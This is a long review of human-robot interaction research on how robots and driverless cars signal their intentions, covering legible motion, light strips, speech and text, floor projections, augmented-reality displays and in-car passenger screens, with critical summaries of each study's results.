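Watching a video is easier than doing a job while a robot moves nearby. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with predictable, legible and "functional" movement. In functional movement, the arm reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist and wander on the way. The main comparison used an order in which the two possible cups stood close together.

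The researchers timed how long people took to identify the cup after the arm started to move. Legible movement cut this time by 33% compared with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. People took much longer with functional movement than with either of the others. On another order, with the cups far apart, legible and predictable movements did equally well, as the theory predicts.

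The time to finish the whole order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable movement. Some participants identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, which lost some of the time they had saved. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version overall. Ratings of trust, fluency and the robot's capability were slightly higher for the legible version, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the clearest benefit was that people knew the goal sooner.

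The participants also tended to say that they would have expected the legible movement. Some called the direct movement inefficient, or falsely remembered it as starting towards the wrong cup. When 16 other people watched videos without having to guess a goal, they chose the direct movement as the expected one about 70% of the time. People who had found a movement helpful seem to have decided afterwards that it had been natural. Ratings of predictability taken after a joint task are therefore poor evidence of what people could have predicted beforehand.

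The functional movements, which the software planned only to avoid collisions, show that a robot can mislead people by accident. The researchers had deliberately picked the least legible path from a small set, and in some of these movements the arm seemed to be going for the wrong cup until the very end. One participant said the robot had "tricked me", and others thought it was searching or playing.

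### Showing forethought

Legible motion helps once the robot is moving, but the start of a movement can also surprise people. Robots often stand still while they compute a plan and then move suddenly. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, report that even robotics researchers sometimes mistake a computing robot for an idle one and have narrowly avoided being hit by its arm. Animators deal with a similar problem through *anticipation*, a small movement that prepares the audience for the main one. For example, a character looks at an object before snatching it.

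Takayama and colleagues, including an animator at Pixar, made short animations of the PR2 robot opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering a person into a room or asking for help plugging itself in. In some versions the robot showed forethought. For example, it looked in the direction it was about to turn, or studied the door handle and scratched its head. In the other versions it made only the movements the task required. The 273 viewers watched clips that ended before the main action, then wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do and rated how sure they were.

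Forethought did not make viewers' descriptions significantly more accurate. The researchers marked a description as correct if it contained a suitable verb, such as "open" or "enter". Forethought did raise viewers' average confidence in their descriptions, from 5.20 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale. Viewers also found the robot more appealing (4.83 against 4.27) and more approachable (5.05 against 4.54).

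Making people more confident without making them more accurate is not obviously good, since a person who is sure of a wrong guess may step into the robot's path. However, the accuracy test was not demanding. Viewers could often guess the answer from the scene, and 84% of descriptions of the door clip were correct, against 29% for the ushering clip. Viewers could also replay the clips, and nobody timed their answers, so the experiment could not have detected whether forethought helps people notice earlier that a robot is about to act, which is its main purpose in animation.

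### When there is no room to exaggerate

Exaggerating a movement takes time as well as space. In the tea experiment, every movement had the same duration, so the arm moved faster along the longer, legible path. A robot already moving at its top speed can't do that. On the 11% longer path in the worked example, it would take 11% longer to arrive, so the pair would finish sooner only if the person saved more time than that by guessing early.

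Exaggerating a movement doesn't help with some arrangements of goals. If three cups stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the most legible path is the direct one, because a swerve to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup. Exaggeration also depends on the observer knowing which objects the robot might be reaching for. If the robot swerves right to show that it isn't reaching for the left-hand cup, someone who hasn't noticed that cup sees no ambiguity to resolve, and someone who thinks the robot might be reaching for a spoon further to the right may take the swerve as a sign that it is. Obstacles are also a problem, since the planner may steer closer to one than people expect in order to rule out another goal.

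Crowds are harder still, because a wide swerve away from one pedestrian may lead into the path of another. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes two common failures in crowds. In the "reciprocal dance", a robot and a pedestrian each fail to anticipate the other and sidestep back and forth. In the "freezing robot" problem, the robot is so uncertain about where people will go that it finds no safe path and stops, giving no clue about which way it will eventually go.

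A robot in a corridor is plainly heading for the far end, so the predictable path is already the most legible one. But showing the destination is of little use to an oncoming pedestrian, who still doesn't know on which side the robot will pass. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) therefore use a planner that can treat "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" as the candidate goals, instead of destinations. It keeps recalculating the robot's path as the person moves.

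In one study, 45 people walked up and down a hallway placing stickers while a robot came the other way. They walked more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination. They also rated the robot as more competent and less demanding to deal with when it signalled its passing side. The effect was strongest when the robot updated its choice of side in response to the person. However, smoothness is an indirect measure, and a smooth walk can also mean that the robot did most of the avoiding.

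A second study, also with 45 people, tested legible movement on distracted pedestrians. The model represents inattention with a number, λ, that divides the costs. Raising λ from 1, its value in the worked example, to 2 would lower the observer's confidence at the halfway point of the exaggerated path from 76% to 64%. As λ grows further, confidence approaches 50%, where the path gives the observer no information. Even so, legible movement helped real pedestrians walk smoothly while distracted, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently improve.

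### Several observers and learned models

The original score assumes one observer who sees the whole path. In a restaurant, several customers may be wondering whether a robot is bringing food to their table, and a pillar may hide part of its route from some of them. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate score for each observer from the part of the path that person can see. An early swerve doesn't help a customer who sees only the last few metres, so the robot has to make its goal clear again when it comes into her view. Where two people's views overlap, a single movement has to serve both, even though it may be the first thing one of them sees and the last thing the other sees. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) takes up a related problem in teams and extends the observer model from single movements to sequences of decisions.

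Other recent work tries to avoid specifying observers' expectations by hand. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), researchers now often learn the features of legible motion from data. Some use diffusion models, neural networks that generate a movement by gradually refining random noise. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this approach to produce movements whose expressiveness can be turned up or down. That would suit a robot that needs a wide swerve in an ambiguous scene and none in a clear one.

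*Legible Shared Autonomy* also changes what the movement conveys. It deals with robots that help users achieve their goals, such as an arm that assists the user's steering. The robot has no goal of its own, so its movement shows which object it predicts the user wants, and how much control it takes shows its confidence in that prediction. If the arm starts drifting towards the wrong cup, the user can see the mistake and correct it before the arm gets there.

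### A goal without a reason

Even a perfectly legible movement conveys only as much as a "what" message. A person watching the tea robot can tell that it will take the blue cup, but not why it is fetching that one first. Pedestrians often read a car's braking as a sign that it will stop, without learning whether it has detected them or has a fault. Movement is also a fairly weak way to convey the action itself. In an online test of a four-legged robot, reported in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), people predicted the robot's next action correctly about 44% of the time from body motion, 88% from text and 14% with no signal.

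Observers may also supply their own reason for a movement. One of the five people who described how HERB would reach for an object expected its hand to come in from the right, because the hand was large and might otherwise knock over the neighboring object. The legible movement does come in from the right, so seeing it would have seemed to her to confirm her explanation, even though the planner generates that path to show which object the robot is reaching for.

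## What can a robot convey with lights, words and projected paths?

If movement doesn't show enough, a robot can use extra equipment, such as lights, a screen, a loudspeaker or a projector. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on robots that communicate what they are going to do, and sorts the 172 separate messages found in them into four types.

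| Type of message | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 93 | A forklift projects its route onto the floor |
| State | 39 | A screen shows the word "moving" |
| Instruction | 27 | A robot asks someone to press a lift button |
| Attention | 13 | A sound warns of a possible collision |

A robot often has to combine different types of signals. A warehouse worker who is busy with a task may not see an arrow on the floor until a sound makes her look up.

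Motion messages tell people what a robot does, but not why. The review's closest category to an explanation is a type of state message that shows what the robot has detected around it, and only 12 of the 172 messages were of this type. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to build, so they don't show which messages work. The review also excluded the external displays that driverless cars carry for pedestrians.

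Pascher and colleagues also distinguish messages by whether they were linked to a place. In 105 cases the message appeared at the place it concerned or pointed towards it, like a line on the floor along the robot's route. The other 67 messages, such as a flashing lamp or a spoken sentence, had no such link, so people had to work out where the robot would go.

### How a light signal is built

CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University, carries objects and escorts visitors around a building. It cannot press lift buttons, so it asks passers-by for help, but people further down the corridor can't hear its speech or read its screen. Baraka and Veloso therefore added strips of coloured lights, which are visible from a distance and can show a message for as long as it applies (*Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, 2018).

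CoBot's software chooses a signal by combining stored facts into conditions that matter to people nearby. "Blocked by an obstacle", for example, is true if the robot's task is to drive somewhere and something is in its path. Each condition has a light pattern, which a related number can adjust. While CoBot escorts a visitor, a green bar climbs the strip in proportion to the distance covered. If several conditions are true at once, the software follows an order of priority. Being blocked outranks escorting, so if someone steps in front of the robot, a red pulse replaces the green bar.

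Each light pattern has a colour, a period and a shape, which is how the brightness changes during one period. The red pulse repeats every 1.5 seconds, brightening for about 0.4 seconds and then fading for the rest. Baraka and Veloso chose this rhythm to suggest something pushing against an obstacle.

Another strip, around the robot's base, works as a turn signal. The software lights the strip's left or right side when the robot comes within a set distance of a sufficiently sharp corner in its planned path. The signal is accurate because the software derives it from the path the robot follows.

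The red pulse conveys much less about the robot's reasons. CoBot uses it when an obstacle blocks the way, when a user interrupts it through its touchscreen and when a component fails. Baraka and Veloso grouped these conditions because a small set of signals is easier to read, and left the details to the screen or voice. But someone who sees only the light can't tell whether to step aside or call a technician.

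Designers also run out of colours quickly. On CoBot's upper strip, red means the robot is stuck, while on the lower strip it means the robot is driving fast. *Human-Robot Communication*, a paper on light signals for robots, lists such overlap between operating states among the technology's main shortcomings and suggests standard signals as a remedy.

### Testing CoBot's lights

To choose the patterns for the upper strip, Baraka and Veloso asked 38 people with a background in robotics, design or engineering what would suit a robot that was blocked, waiting for help or escorting someone. About half (53%) chose red for the blocked robot, and 39% chose soft blue for the waiting one. Red and green were the most popular colours for the progress bar, with only 27% of the votes. Once the robot was in service, the red in the progress bar confused people who had learned to associate red with being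 blocked, so the designers replaced the red with a faint dark blue.

In an online test, 42 other people watched nine videos of CoBot and chose one of four explanations for what it was doing. The half who saw the robot with its lights on were right 76% of the time, and the half who saw it with its lights off were right 56% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so people could work out a good deal from the scene alone. Most of the questions were about the present, such as why the robot had stopped. The test therefore shows that the lights helped people understand the robot's current state, but not that they helped people predict its next action. It did not include the turn signal.

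The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted CoBot or robots in general, but people who saw the lights disagreed more strongly with the statement that the videos had lowered their trust in robots.

Baraka and Veloso then placed the robot by the lifts on three floors of a university building, with a request on its screen to press the button. With the lights on, 17 of 30 passers-by pressed it, compared with 7 of 30 with the lights off. The difference is 33 percentage points, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 57. It isn't clear that anyone understood the pattern, because the pulsing light may simply have made people look at the screen. A condition with an arbitrary light pattern would have helped to separate these explanations.

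### Turn signals away from the road

People can misread a turn signal on a robot, even though most know turn signals from cars. *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot study with 13 people. Some took the flashing light to mean that the robot was about to move to that side, while others took it as an instruction to move there themselves, which would put them directly in the robot's way. The team had expected people to understand the signal without help.

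For the main experiment, the researchers built a corridor 17.5 metres long and so narrow that a person and a robot could pass only if they moved to opposite sides. Forty people each walked down it once towards an oncoming robot. In the conditions with a signal, a yellow light began to flash on one side of the robot when the person was 7 metres away. The robot moved to that side when they were 2.75 metres apart. It drove at 0.75 metres per second, so someone walking at 1.25 metres per second had about two seconds' notice of the move.

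For half the participants, the robot also changed lanes once at the far end of the corridor, well before it met the person. Nobody drew attention to this demonstration. The researchers counted a conflict if the robot and the person got in each other's way or the person had to correct course abruptly.

| | Conflicts without the light | Conflicts with the light |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
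| One demonstration | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The light did almost nothing to help people who hadn't seen it before, but it worked for people who had seen it used once. Fernandez and colleagues designed the encounter to produce conflicts by having the robot always move, at the last possible moment, to the side most people choose, so conflict rates would be lower in an ordinary corridor. Ten people per condition is also too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the light without a demonstration. The demonstration also made the robot's route more winding, which may have made people more careful.

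The researchers planned to have their robots make a few lane changes in front of people who hadn't encountered them before. This can't help someone who first meets a robot as it comes round a corner. The experiment tested people seconds after the demonstration, so it doesn't show how long they would remember what the signal meant. The signal also resembled one they knew from driving, and a completely new signal might take more than one demonstration to learn.

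A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, can fly sideways or backwards without turning, so people can't tell where it is going from the way it faces. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015), in *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*, explored ways for drones to signal their flight intentions to people nearby, including an array of lights that shows a quadcopter's direction of travel. A drone can also climb and descend, which a car's left and right signals can't express. Ma, Ma and Zhou (2025), in *Characterization of Motion and Warning Light Signals for Flying Robots*, propose a code in which four lights represent a drone's coming actions and its warnings. Such a code can express more than a turn signal, but people have to learn more to read it.

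### Lights, words and body movement on the same robot

Finding out which kind of signal works better requires testing them against each other. In the 2026 online experiment that compared body movement with text, Cohen and colleagues also tested lights and speech on the same four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. Each of the 210 participants watched ten clips, about ten seconds long, in which the robot was about to turn, start moving, pass a pedestrian or deal with a crosswalk. After each clip, they predicted the robot's next action from six options and rated, from 1 to 7, their confidence and how far they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

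| Signal | Example for a left turn | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14% |
| Body movement | The robot twists to the left | 44% |
| Lights | A light on the left | 58% |
| Speech | A voice announces a left turn | 82% |
| Text | "TURNING LEFT" on a display | 88% |

Guessing at random among six options would give about 17%, so people could predict almost nothing from the clips without a signal.

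Words did best partly because the text "TURNING LEFT" nearly matched one of the possible answers, "Turn Left", so viewers only had to match the words. The researchers had also enlarged the display in the clips and shown participants a diagram of the signals beforehand. The results show how well people can read each signal under nearly ideal conditions, but a pedestrian might see the robot from behind, stand next to a noisy road or not know the language. The experiment also didn't measure how quickly people understood a signal, which matters if they have to get out of the way.

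Body movement tripled the share of correct predictions but slightly lowered confidence, from about 4.7 with no signal to 4.2. Text and speech raised both accuracy and confidence. Takayama and colleagues had found that when their animated robot showed forethought, viewers became more confident but no more accurate.

Average trust was about 4.5 with no signal and a little over 5 with text or speech, but the differences were not statistically significant. Measuring only trust would have missed the large differences in prediction.

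Some clips combined signals that agreed, such as a twist to the left with a light on the left. Adding a matching signal to text, speech or lights did not make predictions more accurate, for text and speech perhaps partly because there was little room for improvement. Confidence was highest, at about 6.1, when two signals other than body movement agreed.

### From video to a robot in the room

Cohen and colleagues warn that online videos may overstate how well text, speech and lights work in person. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same test online and in person. Their robot was a wheeled base with a light strip, and for half of the messages it carried NAO, a small humanoid robot that could speak and gesture.

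The base and NAO could each send the same five messages. The base announced a turn with a yellow light sweeping along the strip, while NAO turned its head, pointed and said "Turning left." The base announced an error by pulsing red, while NAO shook its head, crossed its arms and said that something had gone wrong. The other three messages were a request for attention, a request to clear an obstacle and a sign that the robot was operating normally.

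The researchers analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and from 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich, who watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30. After each message, participants chose its meaning from six options. Schreiter and colleagues call the share of correct answers "legibility", which is a different measure from the legibility score for movement. The table combines the answers from both settings.

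| Message | Correct with lights | Correct with speech and gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |
| Turn | 33% | 77% |

Red lights conveyed an error fairly well, probably because people already associate red with warnings. The yellow light was a poor signal for a turn. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that a signal borrowed from cars is less clear outside traffic, which fits the result of the corridor experiment. The higher score for lights in Cohen and colleagues' study may be partly due to the diagram that participants saw first.

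Even the 77% for speech and gesture does not mean that people knew where the robot would go, because the correct answer was only that the robot "announced to turn", and participants didn't have to choose a side. "Left" could easily mislead someone facing the robot, because the robot's left is on that person's right. NAO's outstretched arm might resolve the doubt, but the question didn't test whether it did. Because the turn message used the voice, arm and head together, the comparison also can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

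For the obstacle message, lights appeared to do better. The researchers counted "error" as the correct answer, and 77% of participants chose it with lights, 54% with speech and gesture, and 28% with gesture alone. However, the spoken message asked people to clear the way, so someone who understood it perfectly might reasonably have answered that the robot was trying to get attention, which counted as wrong. The red light for an obstacle was also much like the one for an internal fault, so participants who answered "error" could not have learned from the light that they needed to move something.

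Across all the messages, the share of correct answers fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum. The drop was larger for lights than for speech and gesture. The researchers attribute it to noise, distraction and awkward viewing angles, although they had screened off the area and asked everyone to watch. The conditions also differed in other ways. For example, people online could replay a video, while museum visitors saw each message live and in a group. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the robot's physical presence, but its results are a good reason to expect lower scores in a real corridor than in an online test.

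### Paths on the floor

A robot can use a projector to draw the next part of its planned path as a line on the floor. People walking nearby can compare the line directly with their own route, without having to work out which place a word like "left" refers to. The software adjusts the image as the robot moves so that the line stays in the right place.

Coovert and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial Augmented Reality as a Method for a Mobile Robot*, tested an early version that projected arrows and a simplified map. They asked people at different moments where the robot would go next as it steered around traffic cones in a hallway. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021), in its summary of the experiment, reports that the projections made an observable difference.

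Later studies looked at how people moved. When Watanabe and colleagues projected the path of a robotic wheelchair, people walking nearby moved towards the wall earlier and did not stop, according to the same summary. Chadalavada (2016), in *Human Robot Interaction for Autonomous Systems in Industrial Environments*, fitted a projector to a driverless forklift, which shares the floor with workers on foot. Pascher and colleagues report that in the Chadalavada group's experiments people felt safer, chose safer walking routes and could come closer to the vehicle without triggering its safety stop.

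Moving aside earlier is useful in itself, and it suggests that people knew sooner where the robot would go. But people might also avoid a bright patch on the floor without knowing what it means. A stronger test would be to project a path that bends and check whether people keep clear of the bend before the robot gets there.

In another experiment in the review, Hetherington and colleagues found that people understood an arrow projected on the floor better than flashing lights on the robot and considered it more socially acceptable. An arrow that starts at the robot and runs along its route makes it clearer who is going to move. People could still misread it, since arrows on the floors of shops and hospitals usually show people where to walk.

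A projected path shows what the robot will do but not why. The projector could add a reason by also marking what the robot has detected. In work the review describes, Han and colleagues projected outlines around the objects a robot had recognised on a table, so that a supervisor could check them before the robot reached for anything. A delivery robot could likewise outline a box on the floor and draw its path bending around the box.

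People can see a projected path only where the floor is clear and dark enough. In a crowd, feet and bags cover it. A projector on the robot also has a limited range. A robot that drives at 0.75 metres per second and projects the next 3 metres of its path gives four seconds' notice. Pascher and colleagues note that a projector fixed in the room could cover a larger area, but then the signal would work only in that room.

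*Bi-directional navigation intent communication using spatial augmented reality and eye-tracking glasses* (2020), by the researchers behind the forklift work, combines floor projection with glasses that record where a person is looking. The robot can then also learn something about where the person intends to go.

### Paths in a headset or on a phone

*Augmented reality* adds computer graphics to a person's view of their real surroundings, usually through a headset or a phone. Unlike a projector, it can draw a path in mid-air, so it suits drones and robot arms. In the review, headsets displayed 35 of the 74 messages that marked an exact location.

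Walker and colleagues (2018) tried several such displays for a drone. As Pascher and colleagues describe them, one made the drone look like a large eye that always faced its direction of travel, with a lens that changed focus with the distance to the next target. Another showed the drone's position relative to the wearer on a small radar map in the corner of the view. The displays significantly improved people's understanding of where the drone was going. Some participants had little use for the radar because they were always facing the drone, but someone with other work to do might not be.

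The graphics can also vary in how much of the plan they show. Tsamis and colleagues drew a robot arm's coming path as a row of small spheres and put a transparent red sphere around the space in which the arm would move. The red sphere shows only where to keep out, which may be enough for a worker who just wants to avoid the arm, but one who is waiting for it to deliver a part needs to see the path. With the system, people completed the task more efficiently, interrupted the work less often, and reported feeling safer and trusting the robot more. Because the researchers tested the two graphics together, the results don't show which of them helped.

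A phone is cheaper than a headset, and most people already carry one. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a study with Bowling Green State University in which a smartphone overlaid a robot's plans on the camera image. Green dots marked the route, a pin with an arrow showed where the robot would stop and which way it would face, and the display also showed safety zones. Someone who wants to know where a robot is going can check their phone, but a pedestrian who doesn't expect the robot has no reason to take one out.

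### Choosing a channel

The table compares the channels for someone who meets a robot without any training.

| Channel | Direction | Reason | What people must learn | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Left or right, but people may misread whose movement it concerns | A broad state such as "error", without the cause | The code, sometimes from a single demonstration | Anyone with a clear view, even from far away |
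| Text | Yes, but from the robot's point of view | Any reason that fits on the display | Nothing new if they can read the language | People close to the screen and in front of it |
| Speech | Yes, but from the robot's point of view | Any reason short enough to say in time | Nothing new if they know the language | Anyone within earshot, including people looking elsewhere |
| Path on the floor | The exact route for the next few metres | Only if the image also marks what the robot has detected | Probably little | Anyone who can see that part of the floor |
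| Headset or phone | The exact route, including in mid-air | Only if the image also marks what the robot has detected | How to use the device | Only the person using the device |

Schreiter and colleagues recommend simple lights for the robot's general state and richer signals for its intentions. The review also contains some support for mixing channels. Bolano and colleagues combined screens around a robot arm with a spoken description of where the arm was heading, and people understood its movements better, even when it had to change its route.

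Where a signal appears matters as well as its type. LeMasurier and colleagues compared several ways for a humanoid robot at an assembly bench to show that it was about to move. People found a ring of lights on the robot's wrist the easiest to notice and the least confusing, because it was closest to the work.

But an accurate, well-placed signal may still not change what people do. In an experiment by Aubert and colleagues, a person and a robot took items from the same set of bins, and small screens on the bins showed which one the robot would reach into next. The screens did not significantly reduce how often the two got in each other's way. People choosing an item have their own task to think about, and the review recommends an extra cue, such as a sound, for those who are not watching the robot.

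Almost all the studies that Pascher and colleagues reviewed involved one person and one robot. In a warehouse with ten robots, a worker who hears "Turning left" may not know which robot is about to turn. The worker can see which robot a light or projected line comes from, but ten lines on the same floor would soon cross. A headset could show each worker only the routes that cross her own, but a visitor without one would not see any routes.

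## What should a car show its passengers?

A passenger in a driverless car is easier to inform than someone who meets a robot in a corridor, because the passenger can look at a screen for the whole trip. The screen can show anything the driving software has computed. In city traffic, that may include dozens of objects, a forecast for each moving one and the car's planned path, which keeps changing, so designers have to leave most of it out.

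Designers can sort the information a car might show by the stage of the driving software it comes from. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) divides the software into detection, prediction and manoeuvre planning. A display can draw on any of these stages to show what the car has detected, how it predicts the scene will change, or which manoeuvre it plans to make.

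| Stage | What a screen can draw | Question it answers in advance | What the passenger still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An outline around a pedestrian | "Has it seen her?" | Whether the car will stop for her |
| Prediction | A symbol showing that she will probably cross | "Why is it waiting?" | Where the car will go next |
| Manoeuvre planning | The car's path, ending at the crosswalk | "Where is it going?" | Why the path ends there |

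Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, looking at her phone. An outline shows that the car has detected her, but if the car stops and she doesn't move, the passenger may wonder why it stopped. A symbol showing that the car predicts she will cross would explain the stop.

The later stages depend on the earlier ones, so a path that bends around a cyclist is indirect evidence that the car has detected the cyclist. A path that runs straight past the pedestrian is harder to interpret, because the car may have predicted that she will stay where she is, or it may have failed to detect her.

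### Four displays for a sudden crossing

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany have run several experiments on these displays. Before one experiment, they reviewed earlier work and found that every publication reported some gain in trust, but that the scenes and the information differed too much to compare. So in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) tested four displays in the same virtual-reality city. Twenty people each took five rides of about three minutes, one without a display. On every ride, a child, a blind person and a dog crossed unexpectedly in front of the car.

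A head-up display on the windscreen showed a warning triangle and text such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street". An augmented-reality display put similar text next to a turquoise circle around the child. A light strip below the windows lit up in the child's direction and flashed to indicate braking. These three came on 17 metres before the crossing, a distance a car covers in about two seconds at 30 km/h. The fourth display, called "Priority", showed the same text but also coloured important objects throughout the ride, with the most important in red.

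| Display | Mean trust | Mental workload (1 to 20) | Helped people understand the car's intention (1 to 7) | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 5.35 | 2.10 | 4.80 |
| Head-up display | 5.44 | 3.85 | 6.20 | 1.80 |
| Augmented reality | 5.69 | 4.00 | 6.15 | 2.10 |
| Light strip | 5.48 | 3.50 | 5.35 | 2.95 |
| Priority | 5.41 | 6.80 | 6.10 | 3.35 |

All four displays raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, with little difference among the four. The Priority display showed the most information, but people found it the most demanding and the least necessary. The paper is inconsistent about which differences in workload were statistically significant. With only 20 participants, the experiment could easily have missed small differences between displays.

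The comparison with no display is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants knew which ride lacked a display, and the question about intention was whether the "concept" had helped them, so a ride with no concept was bound to score badly. People also thought the car braked and accelerated better when it had a head-up or augmented-reality display, although it drove identically on every ride. Colley and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature improves people's opinion of the others.

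Participants answered one factual question, which was how far away the car was when it recognised a critical situation. Their average estimate was 4.5 metres without a display and between 7 and 9.5 metres with one. The true distance was 17 metres, so they underestimated it even with a display. The experiment did not include a scale for situation awareness.

### Detection, prediction and path tested separately

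Most of the 2021 displays combined the detected hazard with the car's response, so the results can't show which part helped. The 2022 study separated them. Its 216 participants, recruited online in the United States, each watched one of eight versions of a real drive through the busy centre of Ulm. The versions covered every combination of the three stages, including none.

In the detection display, people and cyclists were red, vehicles blue and signs yellow. The prediction display put a circle above each person's head. The circle was dark blue if the software predicted that the person would cross, light blue if it predicted that they wouldn't, and yellow if the prediction was uncertain. Arrows marked the predicted paths of other vehicles, and the manoeuvre display used the same kind of arrows for the car's own path.

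A year later, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, showed 238 people a real drive of nearly seven minutes on calmer streets. Some saw the car's planned path, some the predicted paths of other vehicles, some both and some neither.

| What the display added | 2022 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
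| Detected objects | Reasons for the car's behaviour seemed clearer, but only when the display also showed the path | Not tested |
| Predicted movements | Higher workload (12.4 against 9.9 out of 20), no significant effect on trust | No significant effect on workload or trust |
| The car's planned path | Lower trust (3.11 against 3.54 out of 5), no significant effect on how clear the next action seemed | Higher trust (3.71 against 3.41 out of 5), next action slightly clearer (5.10 against 4.90 out of 7) |

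Neither study found a significant effect on overall situation awareness, which participants rated themselves.

Showing the planned path lowered trust in one study and raised it in the other. Both effects were modest, at less than half a standard deviation. The studies differed in their traffic and drawing style, and the researchers drew the vehicle paths by hand in 2022 but used working prediction and planning software in 2023. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, so the two results don't support a general claim that showing the path builds trust.

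In the 2022 study, adding the path made the reasons for the car's behaviour seem clearer when the display also showed detected objects, but less clear when it didn't. This may be because a path that slows or bends prompts passengers to look for a cause, and the coloured objects supply one.

Predictions did worst in the 2022 study. They made the picture look more cluttered (4.16 against 2.53 out of 7), and viewers who saw them thought the car recognised fewer pedestrians (4.51 against 5.65 out of 7), even though everyone watched the same drive. Some of the predictions were wrong, and the graphics flickered. Colley and colleagues also suggest that viewers were comparing the software's predictions about pedestrians with their own, which would explain the extra workload.

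The researchers concluded that people who saw no display trusted the car too much. That may be true, but the experiment tested only one level of reliability, so it can't show whether the higher or the lower trust ratings were closer to what the car warranted. To show that a display calibrates trust, researchers would have to vary the car's reliability and check whether trust changes with it.

The 2023 paper's abstract reports that showing other vehicles' predicted paths improved perceived safety, but its results section shows no statistically significant difference. A person drove the car during filming, and the software calculated its plan afterwards, so the path on the screen was a plan for a similar drive and did not cause the movements that viewers saw.

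Predictions of how objects will move may be more useful when people have time to study them. Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, tested a display that explained a car's behaviour afterwards. The 16 participants found the detected objects and their predicted motion most important for understanding what had happened. Someone reviewing a puzzling stop can concentrate on one pedestrian's predicted path, while a viewer of the Ulm video had to follow many at once.

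In all three Ulm experiments, participants only rated how clear the car's next action seemed. The experiments did not test whether participants could predict that action correctly, so the results do not show whether any of the displays improved predictions.

### How to draw uncertainty

The software's predictions and plans become less certain the further ahead they reach. A path drawn as a solid line hides this, so designers have looked for ways to show it. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) compared 11 visual properties, including size, transparency, colour and flashing speed. The researchers drew each property at three levels over a picture of the road and asked 46 people to put the three pictures in order. One set of pictures concerned the car's steering, and another its control of speed.

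Hue (red or green, for example) produced the most consistent order. On a scale where 1 means everyone chose the same order, it scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed. Position scored only 0.57 for steering, and graininess only 0.52 for speed.

However, participants were ordering the pictures by urgency. The researchers had substituted this more familiar word because people in a pilot study struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. The result shows that people agree on which colour looks more urgent, but someone who sees a red line on a screen may still not understand that the car is unsure.

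In the first part of their 2023 study, the Ulm researchers showed 280 people a two-minute simulated drive in one of 13 versions. Twelve versions drew the paths as a single line, a double line or a widening cone, with or without a change of colour from blue (certain) to red (uncertain), and with or without fading towards the far end. The thirteenth drew no paths. The versions, including the one without paths, did not differ significantly in trust, perceived safety or workload.

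Fading is a common way to show uncertainty, but it made the scene harder to understand. The single line was easier to understand than the double one, which one participant thought people could mistake for headlights. Colley and colleagues chose the single coloured line for the second part of the study, partly because of Kunze's result. One viewer in that part said the colours made them doubt whether the car could drive at all.

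That reaction would be a problem for a company trying to reassure customers, but some doubt is useful for a driver who may have to take over. Kunze and colleagues describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013) in which seven bars on the instrument panel showed how well the automation could cope. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster when they had to and could spend longer on other tasks. They also trusted the automation less, according to the 2022 Ulm paper.

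More detail has a drawback here too. In his doctoral thesis, Kunze reports a driving-simulator study of displays that show uncertainty for separate functions, such as steering and speed, instead of for the whole system. He concludes that designers who add this detail need to consider the driver's workload in particular.

### Passengers on a driverless bus

Bus passengers are often unfamiliar with the vehicle and have only a few minutes to learn what a screen means. For *What's the Robo-Driver up to?* (2019), Fröhlich, Schatz and colleagues surveyed 56 people who had just taken their first ride in a driverless minibus in Vienna in 2018. The bus ran at 10 km/h on a fixed route, with a trained operator on board. Of the riders, 57% said that a screen should show what the bus had noticed or intended to do. Some asked for obstacles and their distance, as proof that the bus had detected them. Some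 also wanted ordinary information, such as the next stop (36%) and the remaining travel time (29%).

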